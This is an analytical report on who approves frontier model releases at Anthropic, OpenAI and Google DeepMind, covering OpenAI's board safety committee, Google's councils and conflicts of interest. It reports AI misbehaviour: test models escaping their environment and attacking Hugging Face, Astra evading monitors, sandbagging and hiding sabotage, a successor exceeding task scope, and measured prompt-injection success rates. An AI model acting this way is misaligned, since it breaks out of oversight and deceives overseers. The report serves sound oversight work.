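Anthropic's handover was better for outside scrutiny because readers learned both of Kaplan's titles on the day the company named him, after waiting more than a year to learn both of McCandlish's. The written policy had also gained some checks, including internal criticism of each Capability Report and a way to take complaints about the RSO to the directors. But the board no longer approved tests in advance, and the RSO, who had gained that discretion, was again a co-founder with a senior technical job.

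Anthropic chose to be open on this occasion. The second RSP required the company to keep an RSO and to publish changes to the policy before they took effect, but like the first version, it had no rules on appointing or dismissing the officer. Anthropic could therefore have replaced Kaplan the next month without a board vote or a public notice.

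## OpenAI's board safety committee, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's management could reassign the head of Preparedness within days but had no such power over a director, so the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was the company's best hope of a check from outside management. The committee was not independent of management at first, since its founding members in May 2024 included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five of his employees. In September the board turned it into a committee of four directors, without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter was still chair two years later, when Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment, joined.

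Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. But OpenAI did not mention the committee in September 2026 when it announced the release of Astra, its first model with a "Critical" danger rating.

| Member | Time on the committee | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | May to September 2024, as chair | Chair of OpenAI's board |
| Sam Altman | May to September 2024 | Chief executive of OpenAI |
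| Five OpenAI employees | From May 2024, until September at the latest | Heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security; chief scientist |
| Adam D'Angelo | From May 2024 | Chief executive of Quora |
| Nicole Seligman | From May 2024 | Formerly general counsel of Sony |
| Paul Nakasone | From June 2024 | Formerly head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command |
| Zico Kolter | From August 2024, as chair from September | Carnegie Mellon; Bosch and Gray Swan when he joined |
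| Paul Christiano | From September 2026 | Adviser at a US government AI testing centre |

### The first committee

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, the same month Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left the company. The employees on it were Aleksander Madry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). It had no stated power to stop a model, although OpenAI had just begun training its next one.

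Critics quickly noted that six of the nine members worked for OpenAI. Fortune (2024) suggested that Altman's seat could draw scrutiny after Leike's complaint about "shiny products". IT Brew's *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, added that OpenAI had not explained how much influence its outside advisers would have. The company had named two: Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity official who already advised it on security, and John Carlin, formerly of the Justice Department.

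The membership was defensible for a three-month review of procedures, since Weng and Knight knew better than any director where the safeguards were weak. It was unsuitable for overseeing releases because Altman, as chief executive, made the release decisions. He would have been reviewing his own decisions with help from people who reported to him.

The committee seems to have accepted this. Although Altman was a member, it recommended "independent governance for safety & security" and proposed a successor committee without him. The board adopted its recommendations. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, lists Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the new committee's members. Taylor and all the employees on the original committee were also left off.

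### The members' other jobs

D'Angelo has the most obvious outside business interest. He co-founded and runs Quora, which sells access to AI models from OpenAI and its rivals through its Poe service. A delay at OpenAI would keep a new product off Poe, so he has a reason to want releases on time. His interest is weaker than an OpenAI executive's because Quora can sell a competitor's model in the meantime. He also learns about OpenAI's unreleased products before other resellers do.

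Kolter's conflicts of interest come from the same work that qualifies him. In 2023 his research team developed automated methods for bypassing language models' safeguards. When he joined the board in August 2024, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that he was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup, and "Chief Expert" at Bosch, the German engineering company. He had previously been chief data scientist at C3.ai, a business software company.

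Two years later Gray Swan tested Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the firm measured how often hidden instructions in web pages or files could make the model act against its user. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks and estimated that 8.5 percent of them would succeed within 15 tries, down from 27 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Kolter, who chaired the committee overseeing OpenAI's releases, had therefore advised a firm that supplied some of the safety evidence. It is unclear what OpenAI paid for the work, or whether Kolter still had a role at Gray Swan by then. If he did, he should have stepped aside from any judgement that relied on those results.

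Nakasone had left the National Security Agency and Cyber Command in early 2024, as ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board* reported. His knowledge of cyberattacks became very relevant to Astra. OpenAI listed only a past job for Seligman in its September announcement. Neither she nor Nakasone is known to have had a commercial interest as direct as D'Angelo's. But until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only machine-learning researcher among the directors on the committee, so the others had to depend heavily on him or on OpenAI's staff for technical judgement.

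### What the committee could do

Under the September 2024 arrangements, company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for every major release. The committee would also receive regular reports on current and future models, including how they behaved after release, and meet people from OpenAI's safety and security teams. OpenAI also promised a single safety framework for launches, which the committee would approve.

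The committee's main power was to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with a safety concern. OpenAI wrote that the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board", which left unclear what would happen if its four members wanted a delay and the rest of the board did not. Most of the committee's information came from the executives whose plans it was reviewing. Direct contact with the safety teams helped, provided employees felt free to contradict their managers in front of directors.

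The committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025. To raise money more easily, OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit parent, agreed not to object in return for commitments from the company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company and received a stake of about 26 percent, which KPBS (2025) valued at $130 billion.

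The most detailed text is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which makes the SSC a committee of the nonprofit's board, not the company's. It requires the two organisations to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require protective measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The directors can therefore refuse a model because of a danger the Preparedness Framework does not cover, whereas OpenAI's staff committee works mainly from the framework's thresholds.

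On safety and security matters, the agreement also requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The rule covers every decision that SSC members make in that role. Not For Private Gain called this "a critical foundational requirement".

Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but cannot be a director of the company. He can attend all the company's board and committee meetings as an observer, and must receive all the safety information its directors receive. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the same terms and says that, within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

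The memorandum covers both "development and deployment", but the strongest measure it specifies is halting a release. The wording leaves unclear whether a pause in training counts as a protective measure that the committee can order. OpenAI must give the California attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not have to justify a change of members. The memorandum names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring and does not protect his position if the nonprofit's board later wants to replace him.

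### Whether the committee had ever stopped a release

In an interview for the Associated Press, published by Fortune a few days after the restructuring, Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not yet say whether it had ever needed to, because its proceedings were confidential. He also said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

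Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company. Not For Private Gain, quoting the transcript, reports that he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also held models back on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

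This is the best evidence that the SSC has affected releases, and it means Weissman's statement is too strong. But Kolter did not say which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. A two-day delay to finish a report and a two-month delay over a dangerous capability would both fit his description. The absence of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

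Kolter's testimony also weakens the case for confidentiality. He gave a count in open court without revealing anything about the models, and OpenAI could publish the same count every year. Outsiders could then see whether the committee ever acts, and its members could still discuss particular models in private.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026, within about a week of Astra's release. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and also served as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

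Accounts of Christiano's position conflict. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* puts him on the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, while the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation made the appointment and describes it more specifically, so its version is very probably right. The difference matters because the attorneys general required a second director who did not have a vote on both boards, and OpenAI had until late October 2026 to find one. In July it had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they each joined both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Christiano's appointment seems to meet the requirement, although the California text asks for a "current" director, which, read strictly, might mean someone already on the board in 2025.

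He kept a federal job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models. The Foundation says he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second recusal is more valuable because it also keeps him from testing competitors' models while he helps oversee OpenAI. Some conflict remains, because he can apparently still advise the government on standards, which could affect OpenAI and other developers, and he may already know things about rival models from his earlier work there. The government also can no longer use one of its most experienced evaluators to evaluate models.

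Christiano's history with OpenAI is evidence both for and against his independence. He left more than five years before he returned, so he did not owe his career to the current management, but he had helped build the methods that OpenAI uses. The Foundation did not disclose in its announcement whether he still had shares from his time as an employee.

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, stressing that these were subjective beliefs and not the output of a model. He also wrote that his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".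 Because he said this publicly before his first meeting, he will find it harder to approve a risky model quietly later.

### Independence from Altman and from the board

Altman's departure from the committee removed its worst conflict of interest, because he no longer helped review his own release decisions. It also made it easier for OpenAI's safety staff to give the committee bad news, because their chief executive was no longer a member.

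But three of the four remaining members still sat on the company's board. In 2026, until Christiano joined, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who was not also a director of the company. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman help oversee OpenAI's finances and strategy, but must disregard both when they judge a model. The attorneys general tried to manage this with the mission-only rule and yearly training on directors' duties, but neither is easy to enforce. OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, and a director who wants a model released can nearly always argue sincerely that people will benefit from it.

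Company boards routinely give sensitive oversight, such as checking the accounts, to a committee of directors, because directors have legal duties and a right to information that outside advisers lack. The problem with OpenAI's safety committee is that its members can also sit on the board of the business. Kolter, the committee's chair, can see the company's papers and attend its meetings but has no vote. The attorneys general could have required this arrangement for the whole committee, but they required it only for the chair. If the other three members were still serving when Christiano joined, three of the five were directors of the business.

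Altman also remained on the nonprofit's board, which the committee belongs to. He no longer has a vote on the SSC's decisions but probably has one on its membership. KPBS carried a CalMatters report that OpenAI had not responded when asked what safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence.

The committee's part-time directors also need staff to read the evidence for them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told the Associated Press that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter, particularly if the committee could hire staff. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain, whose report Calvin co-signed, found no public sign that the committee had any. Under the California terms, the company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any dispute. So if the committee still has no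 staff, the nonprofit's directors have most likely not insisted. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although it has the power to halt a release.

### From the Hugging Face attack to the Astra slowdown

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, before there was any release for the committee to review. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed cyber tests three days later.

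Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about those warnings at the time. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. The attack exposed a weakness in the committee's design. Its clearest power applies at release, but these models did their damage during testing, so a review before launch can come after the most dangerous period.

Astra, OpenAI's next model, had no part in the attack. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The next day it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It had also begun monitoring Astra's reasoning wherever the model acted as an agent, with alerts that could interrupt risky activity.

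The rating was only one reason for the slowdown. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI later said it had paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face attack. Axios also quoted a White House official who said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release. The public does not know whether or when OpenAI told its own safety committee.

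*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and had estimated the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August.

### Who approved Astra's release

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In a test of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the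 slowdown, but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

The announcement says "we believe" throughout and does not name a decision-maker or mention the SSC. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president of research, and Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, briefed reporters on the safeguards, but explaining a decision to reporters does not show that they made it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release and also opens the system card, lists the model's dangers and protections but does not record who accepted the remaining risk. The system card's account of internal use says that OpenAI introduced tests a model must pass before staff can use it, but not who judged the results.

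If OpenAI followed its usual procedure, Altman or his delegate approved the release on the staff committee's advice, and the SSC reviewed the decision and let it stand. Kolter's testimony supports the last step, since he described a "final review" by the SSC as a normal stage. This account is inferred from procedure because OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September do not directly describe the decision, and the contract that is supposed to contain the SSC's approval right is not public.

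The committee would also have lacked a complete set of rules. The Preparedness Framework then in force, dated April 2025, left the safeguards for a Critical model to a later update. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI rated Astra Critical before publishing that update. OpenAI's staff had chosen the protections during the emergency, so if the directors reviewed them, they had to rely on their own judgement and on what management told them.

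OpenAI disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, a finding that called for an independent opinion. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes hide acts of sabotage. OpenAI answered that Astra was also much less likely to break security rules. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, it never targeted the surrounding computer systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so more than half the time. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI relied on monitors as its second line of defence and was releasing a model that had become better at avoiding them. The SSC had the authority to halt the release over that trade-off even if every threshold permitted it, but its members have not published their views on the matter.

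Late in September OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, according to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Christiano had joined less than three weeks earlier, but the timing alone is no evidence that he or the committee was responsible for the decision. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose each use of the committee's powers in the yearly public report on its mission. The California agreement requires that report but does not require it to cover the committee.

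## Google DeepMind's safety councils, 2023 to 2026

Google DeepMind, the part of Google that builds the Gemini models, relies on committees of executives and has not publicly named a single officer who approves the models. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from more powerful future systems. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page still listed all three in March 2026, and Google does not appear to have announced a change since.

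It is harder to tell which body can block a model's release. In 2025 Google wrote that the RSC made release decisions. In February 2026 it wrote that a "Launch Review forum" approved releases, and in April its safety framework referred only to "the appropriate governance function".

| Body | Known leaders | Leaders' main jobs | Role, as Google has described it | Dates of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
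| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Chief operating officer; vice president for responsibility | Reviews projects and advises teams; made release decisions in 2025 | September 2024 to March 2026 |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | Chief AGI scientist | Recommends measures against extreme risks | September 2024 to March 2026 |
| Google Trust & Safety Compliance Council | Not public | Not public | One of three bodies that could approve a response to a dangerous model | February 2025 |
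| Launch Review forum | Not public | Not public | Approves model releases | February 2026 |
| AGI Futures Council | Not public | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities | February 2026 |

### What the councils do

The RSC has the widest remit. It checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's general rules for its work on AI, and advises teams on their most important work. It could review a partnership that raised privacy problems or a model that might help someone make a weapon. The council also monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments, according to Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of a partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute.

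Legg's council is more specialised. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it studies the risks of artificial general intelligence and makes "recommendations on safety measures". It also works closely with the RSC.

Neither description includes the power to refuse a model. Senior executives may not always need that power, because a team will probably wait if the chief operating officer advises it to. But this works only if the adviser outranks the person who wants the release, and the executives in charge of Gemini are at least as senior as the councils' chairs.

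The more senior AGI Futures Council draws its members from Google's senior management and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). It is the only one of these bodies known to include company directors, so it is Google's nearest equivalent to the safety committee of OpenAI's board. It is a much weaker check, though, because it gives "perspectives and recommendations" on long-term matters and Google does not describe it as reviewing individual models.

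### How the approval clause changed

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. Each uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections.

The first version set out those protections in May 2024 but did not name a body that had to approve them. AGORA reproduces that version in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024).

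The second version, of February 2025, was the most specific. If a model came close enough to a CCL to trigger an alert, staff would draw up a response plan, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve it. The framework gave three examples: Legg's AGI Safety Council, the RSC and the Google Trust & Safety Compliance Council, which belongs to the wider company. A governance body also had to accept the safety argument before general release, and the AGI Safety Council would periodically review how Google was carrying out the framework. The text, in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), left open which council would make the final decision if they disagreed.

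Version 3.0 followed in September 2025. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) referred to "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which made it more important to know who would make them. The next version was the first to describe internal governance.

Google DeepMind published that version, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (2026), on 17 April. The governance section is one short paragraph. It states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but does not say what they are or who holds them. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures", without saying who makes the final decision in a disputed case. It does not name any of the councils. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but called this section "thin" and criticised the framework's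 reliance on internal judgement.

Google may have chosen the vaguer wording because large companies often rename and merge committees, and a general phrase saves rewriting the policy each time. But readers of the 2026 version can no longer name any body that might have approved a response plan, whereas readers in early 2025 could name three.

### A model that could help hackers

Suppose tests suggest that a new Gemini model would give attackers substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks. Under version 3.1, staff first compare the results with an "alert threshold", set slightly below the CCL to give early warning. If the model has crossed it, they assess how close the model is to the CCL and prepare a response plan.

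The plan will usually add protections. If staff judge that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, the plan can instead move the alert threshold. This may be sensible, since a badly set threshold will flag harmless models. But version 3.1, unlike version 2.0, does not require any particular person or group to approve the plan, so the people whose model reached the threshold might also be the ones who move it.

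If the model has reached the CCL itself, staff must build safeguards, test them and write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. Google can then release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. This is a stronger check on paper than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise, but its strength in practice depends on who performs the function. The framework does not rule out a group chosen by the head of Google DeepMind, or the head acting alone.

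The same function can allow a small release to trusted testers without the full capability assessment that normally comes first, if it finds the risk acceptable.

The review also has a limited scope. For misuse dangers such as cyberattacks, it covers releases outside Google but not use by Google's staff. For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, it also covers "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating that research. The review does not apply to further training in either case, although Google's requirements for protecting the model against theft do. This looks like a serious gap for cyber-capable models, given that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing in July 2026.

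Reviewers may also accept a "marginal risk" argument if a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Unlike Anthropic's policy, Google's framework does not require cases that rely heavily on this argument to go to a higher body.

### Who approved Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

The clearest public account of a decision is Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (May 2025), which describes the RSC as Google DeepMind's governance body. The council reviewed early ethics and safety assessments, gave guidance during development, looked at results from evaluators outside the development team and made release decisions. By this account, Ibrahim and King had a safety decision role, which the website's description of their council does not establish.

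Nine months later, the *Progress Report* instead named the Launch Review forum as the body that "approves model releases", and the same passage did not mention the RSC or the AGI Safety Council. Google may have taken the decision away from the RSC between the two documents, or the forum may be a meeting where RSC members exercise the authority they already had. Google did not say which, so Ibrahim and King may have lost their most important power without any visible change in their titles.

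In its account of Gemini 3, a model released in late 2025, Google wrote that it had published a report on why "we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy", but did not identify who "we" were. In that report, Google DeepMind called its estimates of the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. Whoever approved the model therefore had to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

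Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, gives much more detail about evidence. For each danger, its chapter on misuse has sections on threat models, capability assessments and independent outside testing, followed by conclusions. Neither that chapter nor the group of sections on safeguards has a separate section on approval.

Google concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. Under the framework, a model reaches one of the research CCLs if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. What counts as substantial is a matter of judgement, and much of the evidence is about Google's internal progress, which outsiders cannot easily check. It therefore matters who the approver is, and a manager who benefits from faster research should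 not decide alone.

If Google followed the procedure in its February report, the Launch Review forum approved Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's safety work to the public on 13 October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, but neither is known to have made the decision.

### The chairs' other jobs

Ibrahim has the clearest dual post. As chief operating officer, she is responsible for keeping the organisation running, and a delayed model disrupts budgets, staffing and plans across Google DeepMind. She had a public role in safety before the RSC's chairs became well known, and in June 2023 she explained the lab's approach in TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023).

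King's main job is much closer to her council work. As vice president for responsibility, she has less reason than Ibrahim to want a model out quickly, which makes her the nearest Google has to a full-time safety officer with a known council seat. But she also wrote the announcement of version 3.0 with Four Flynn and Anca Dragan (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Presenting the rules in public while chairing a body that applies them is a fairly mild conflict of interest that might make her slower to conclude that the rules are failing.

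Legg combines oversight with research. When Google merged DeepMind with its Brain research team in April 2023, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive, wrote that Legg was one of five people who would choose a new Scientific Board to oversee research (Google DeepMind, 2023). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the whole unit, led that board. Legg's scientific knowledge is a good reason for him to lead a council on extreme risks. However, he has spent his career working towards the technology his council is supposed to be cautious about, and some of the researchers it advises are his close colleagues.

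All three are likely to hold Alphabet shares, as most senior Google employees do. These shares are probably a weaker incentive than equity in OpenAI or Anthropic. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so delaying one Gemini model would affect its share price much less than a similar delay would affect the value of a company that sells little except AI.

A council has a clear advantage over a single officer in handling these conflicts. Colleagues who do not share Ibrahim's interest in a smooth launch can balance it, and removing one member does not leave the post empty, whereas reassigning Madry did at OpenAI. But the balance depends on the other members, whom Google has not named. Google also has not published whether the RSC votes, how many members must agree, or what happens if King objects and Ibrahim does not. If a Gemini model caused serious harm, outsiders would not know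 which member of which council had accepted the risk, while under Anthropic's policy they at least know that the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive both had to approve.

### Safety researchers near the decision

Anca Dragan has led Google DeepMind's work on AI safety and alignment, and Rohin Shah has led its AGI safety and alignment team. Neither is publicly known to hold a vote on releases.

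The researchers still influence what the decision-makers see. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out the company's research plan for preventing misuse and misalignment. Dragan and Legg were among its roughly thirty authors. According to the *Progress Report*, the plan assumes that highly capable AI could exist by 2030. The 2026 framework refers readers to the paper for more on the safeguards a dangerous model would need, so the researchers' ideas have become part of the standard that an approving body applies.

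This is substantial influence, but decision-makers can ignore it. The published procedure does not require Shah's consent before a release, even if his team finds a safeguard inadequate. He would have to persuade people with authority, and he might well succeed, since Legg co-wrote the plan his team works from. This influence alone does not make Shah or Dragan a role-holder. Either could have a seat on the Launch Review forum, whose membership is secret, and might then be judging safeguards that their own team had built.

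### The reorganisation of August and September 2026

Pichai and Hassabis announced new leadership for Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left with several colleagues to start a company. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

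Kavukcuoglu took over. He oversees Gemini's development, the research teams and the Gemini app, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to 9to5Google (2026). He is therefore responsible for building and selling Gemini, and also runs the organisation whose Launch Review forum approves it. Hassabis had a version of the same conflict, as do the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, but what those two companies' chief executives may decide is public. Google has not published whether Kavukcuoglu can overrule the forum, or whether a member who disagreed with him could appeal to Pichai.

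The second change affected the staff who do the testing. In late August The Wall Street Journal's Erin Woo, who had seen an internal email, reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September. According to Shopifreaks' summary of Woo's report, *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Staff told managers they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini teams were building.

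In April 2024, Google moved responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it wrote in *Building for our AI future*.

Moving testers out has some merit, because Kavukcuoglu cannot cut the budget or remove the managers of a team that upsets him if it does not report to him. If Google had moved the team to an internal audit department, that might have been an improvement. But global affairs has its own reasons to dislike bad news, since it defends the company to governments and the public. And testers who learn late about a change to a model cannot test it properly, however independent their reporting line. The staff's concern about access therefore seems the more serious of the two.

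The move may also affect King, whose title suggests that she led the team, although the reports do not confirm this. If she moved with it, one of the RSC's chairs now works for the department that manages Google's political relationships. If she stayed, she may have lost most of the people who gave her independent information. Google does not appear to have announced whether she moved.

### How much the long tenures prove

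Legg led the AGI Safety Council from at least September 2024, when Belias, the company's head of product policy, named him as its leader in a presentation (Belias, 2024), until at least March 2026. That is twice as long as Madry spent in charge of Preparedness at OpenAI. Google calls the RSC "longstanding", and its chairs served long enough to follow both Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. This experience is useful because a chair who remembers which safeguard failed last time is harder to mislead, and one who has been through several launches may feel safer raising an objection.

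A long tenure could also mean that a chair seldom objects. Kolter gave a count of delays in court for OpenAI's committee, but Google has not published one for either of its councils, so their record does not show whether job security made the chairs more willing to object.

The evidence that the councils have been stable is also weaker than it looks. Google has named three leaders but not the councils' other members, so it could have replaced all of those other members without outsiders noticing. Belias described the councils in 2024 in nearly the same sentences that were on the website eighteen months later. This could mean that the councils' work had not changed, or only that nobody had rewritten the page.

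Over the same period, Google stopped naming the RSC as the body that approves releases and named the Launch Review forum instead. It also removed the councils' names from the framework. Google DeepMind's leaders kept their titles while the published account of their authority changed, so tracking departures alone would not have revealed the change, whereas at OpenAI a change of leader was often the first sign that safety work had been reorganised.

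## OpenAI moves preparedness from a person to a committee, 2025

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led OpenAI's Preparedness team since July 2024, stepped down in late March 2025, and OpenAI left the post empty for about ten months. During that time a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), handled governance under Sandhini Agarwal, a long-serving employee, while several teams shared the technical work. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new Head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. The job involved leading work on tests and safeguards, with no stated power to approve or stop a model.

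### Candela's exit

Candela disclosed on LinkedIn on 14 April that he had left the post, which OpenAI had not announced. He described himself as an intern and said he had joined a team working on healthcare uses of AI three weeks earlier and was writing code again after 11 years. A spokesperson told Obsolete that he had been "really closely involved" in preparing the next Preparedness Framework and would probably stay involved "in some capacity". By December he was leading OpenAI's recruiting, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

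Candela described himself as a manager who missed hands-on work, and nothing public contradicts him or suggests a dispute. More surprisingly, OpenAI did not name a successor or even an acting head.

The spokesperson said OpenAI had restructured its safety organisation, consolidating "all governance" under the SAG and dividing preparedness work among teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. Agarwal had already chaired the SAG for two months, so she started in about mid-February, more than a month before Candela left. OpenAI therefore probably began moving authority to the committee while it still had a Head of Preparedness.

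The committee dated from 2023, although Obsolete's article implies that it was new. The change was that the committee no longer worked alongside a separate Preparedness team with its own leader and its own reporting line to the board.

### What changed in the April 2025 framework

OpenAI published the revised Preparedness Framework on 15 April, the day after Candela's message. As before, test results go to the SAG, which advises management, and the board can reverse management's decision. The revision mostly changes who has to start the process and who has to be told.

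| Step | December 2023 framework | April 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and running tests | Preparedness team | No specific team |
| Requesting an urgent review | Preparedness team | "We" |
| Regular risk report | Monthly, to the SAG, management and the board | None required |
| Choosing the SAG's members and chair | Management, in consultation with the board | Management |
| Getting documents to the board | Automatic | The board's safety committee can require them |
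| Final decision on release | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive or a delegate |

A hypothetical case in OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* illustrates the first two rows. After discovering a much better way of prompting a model, the Preparedness team forecasts that a model in training will reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks within six months, and it asks the SAG for a fast-track review. The SAG and the chief executive accept the evidence, and OpenAI stops developing the model until it has protections to reduce the risk. The board sees the decision and lets it stand.

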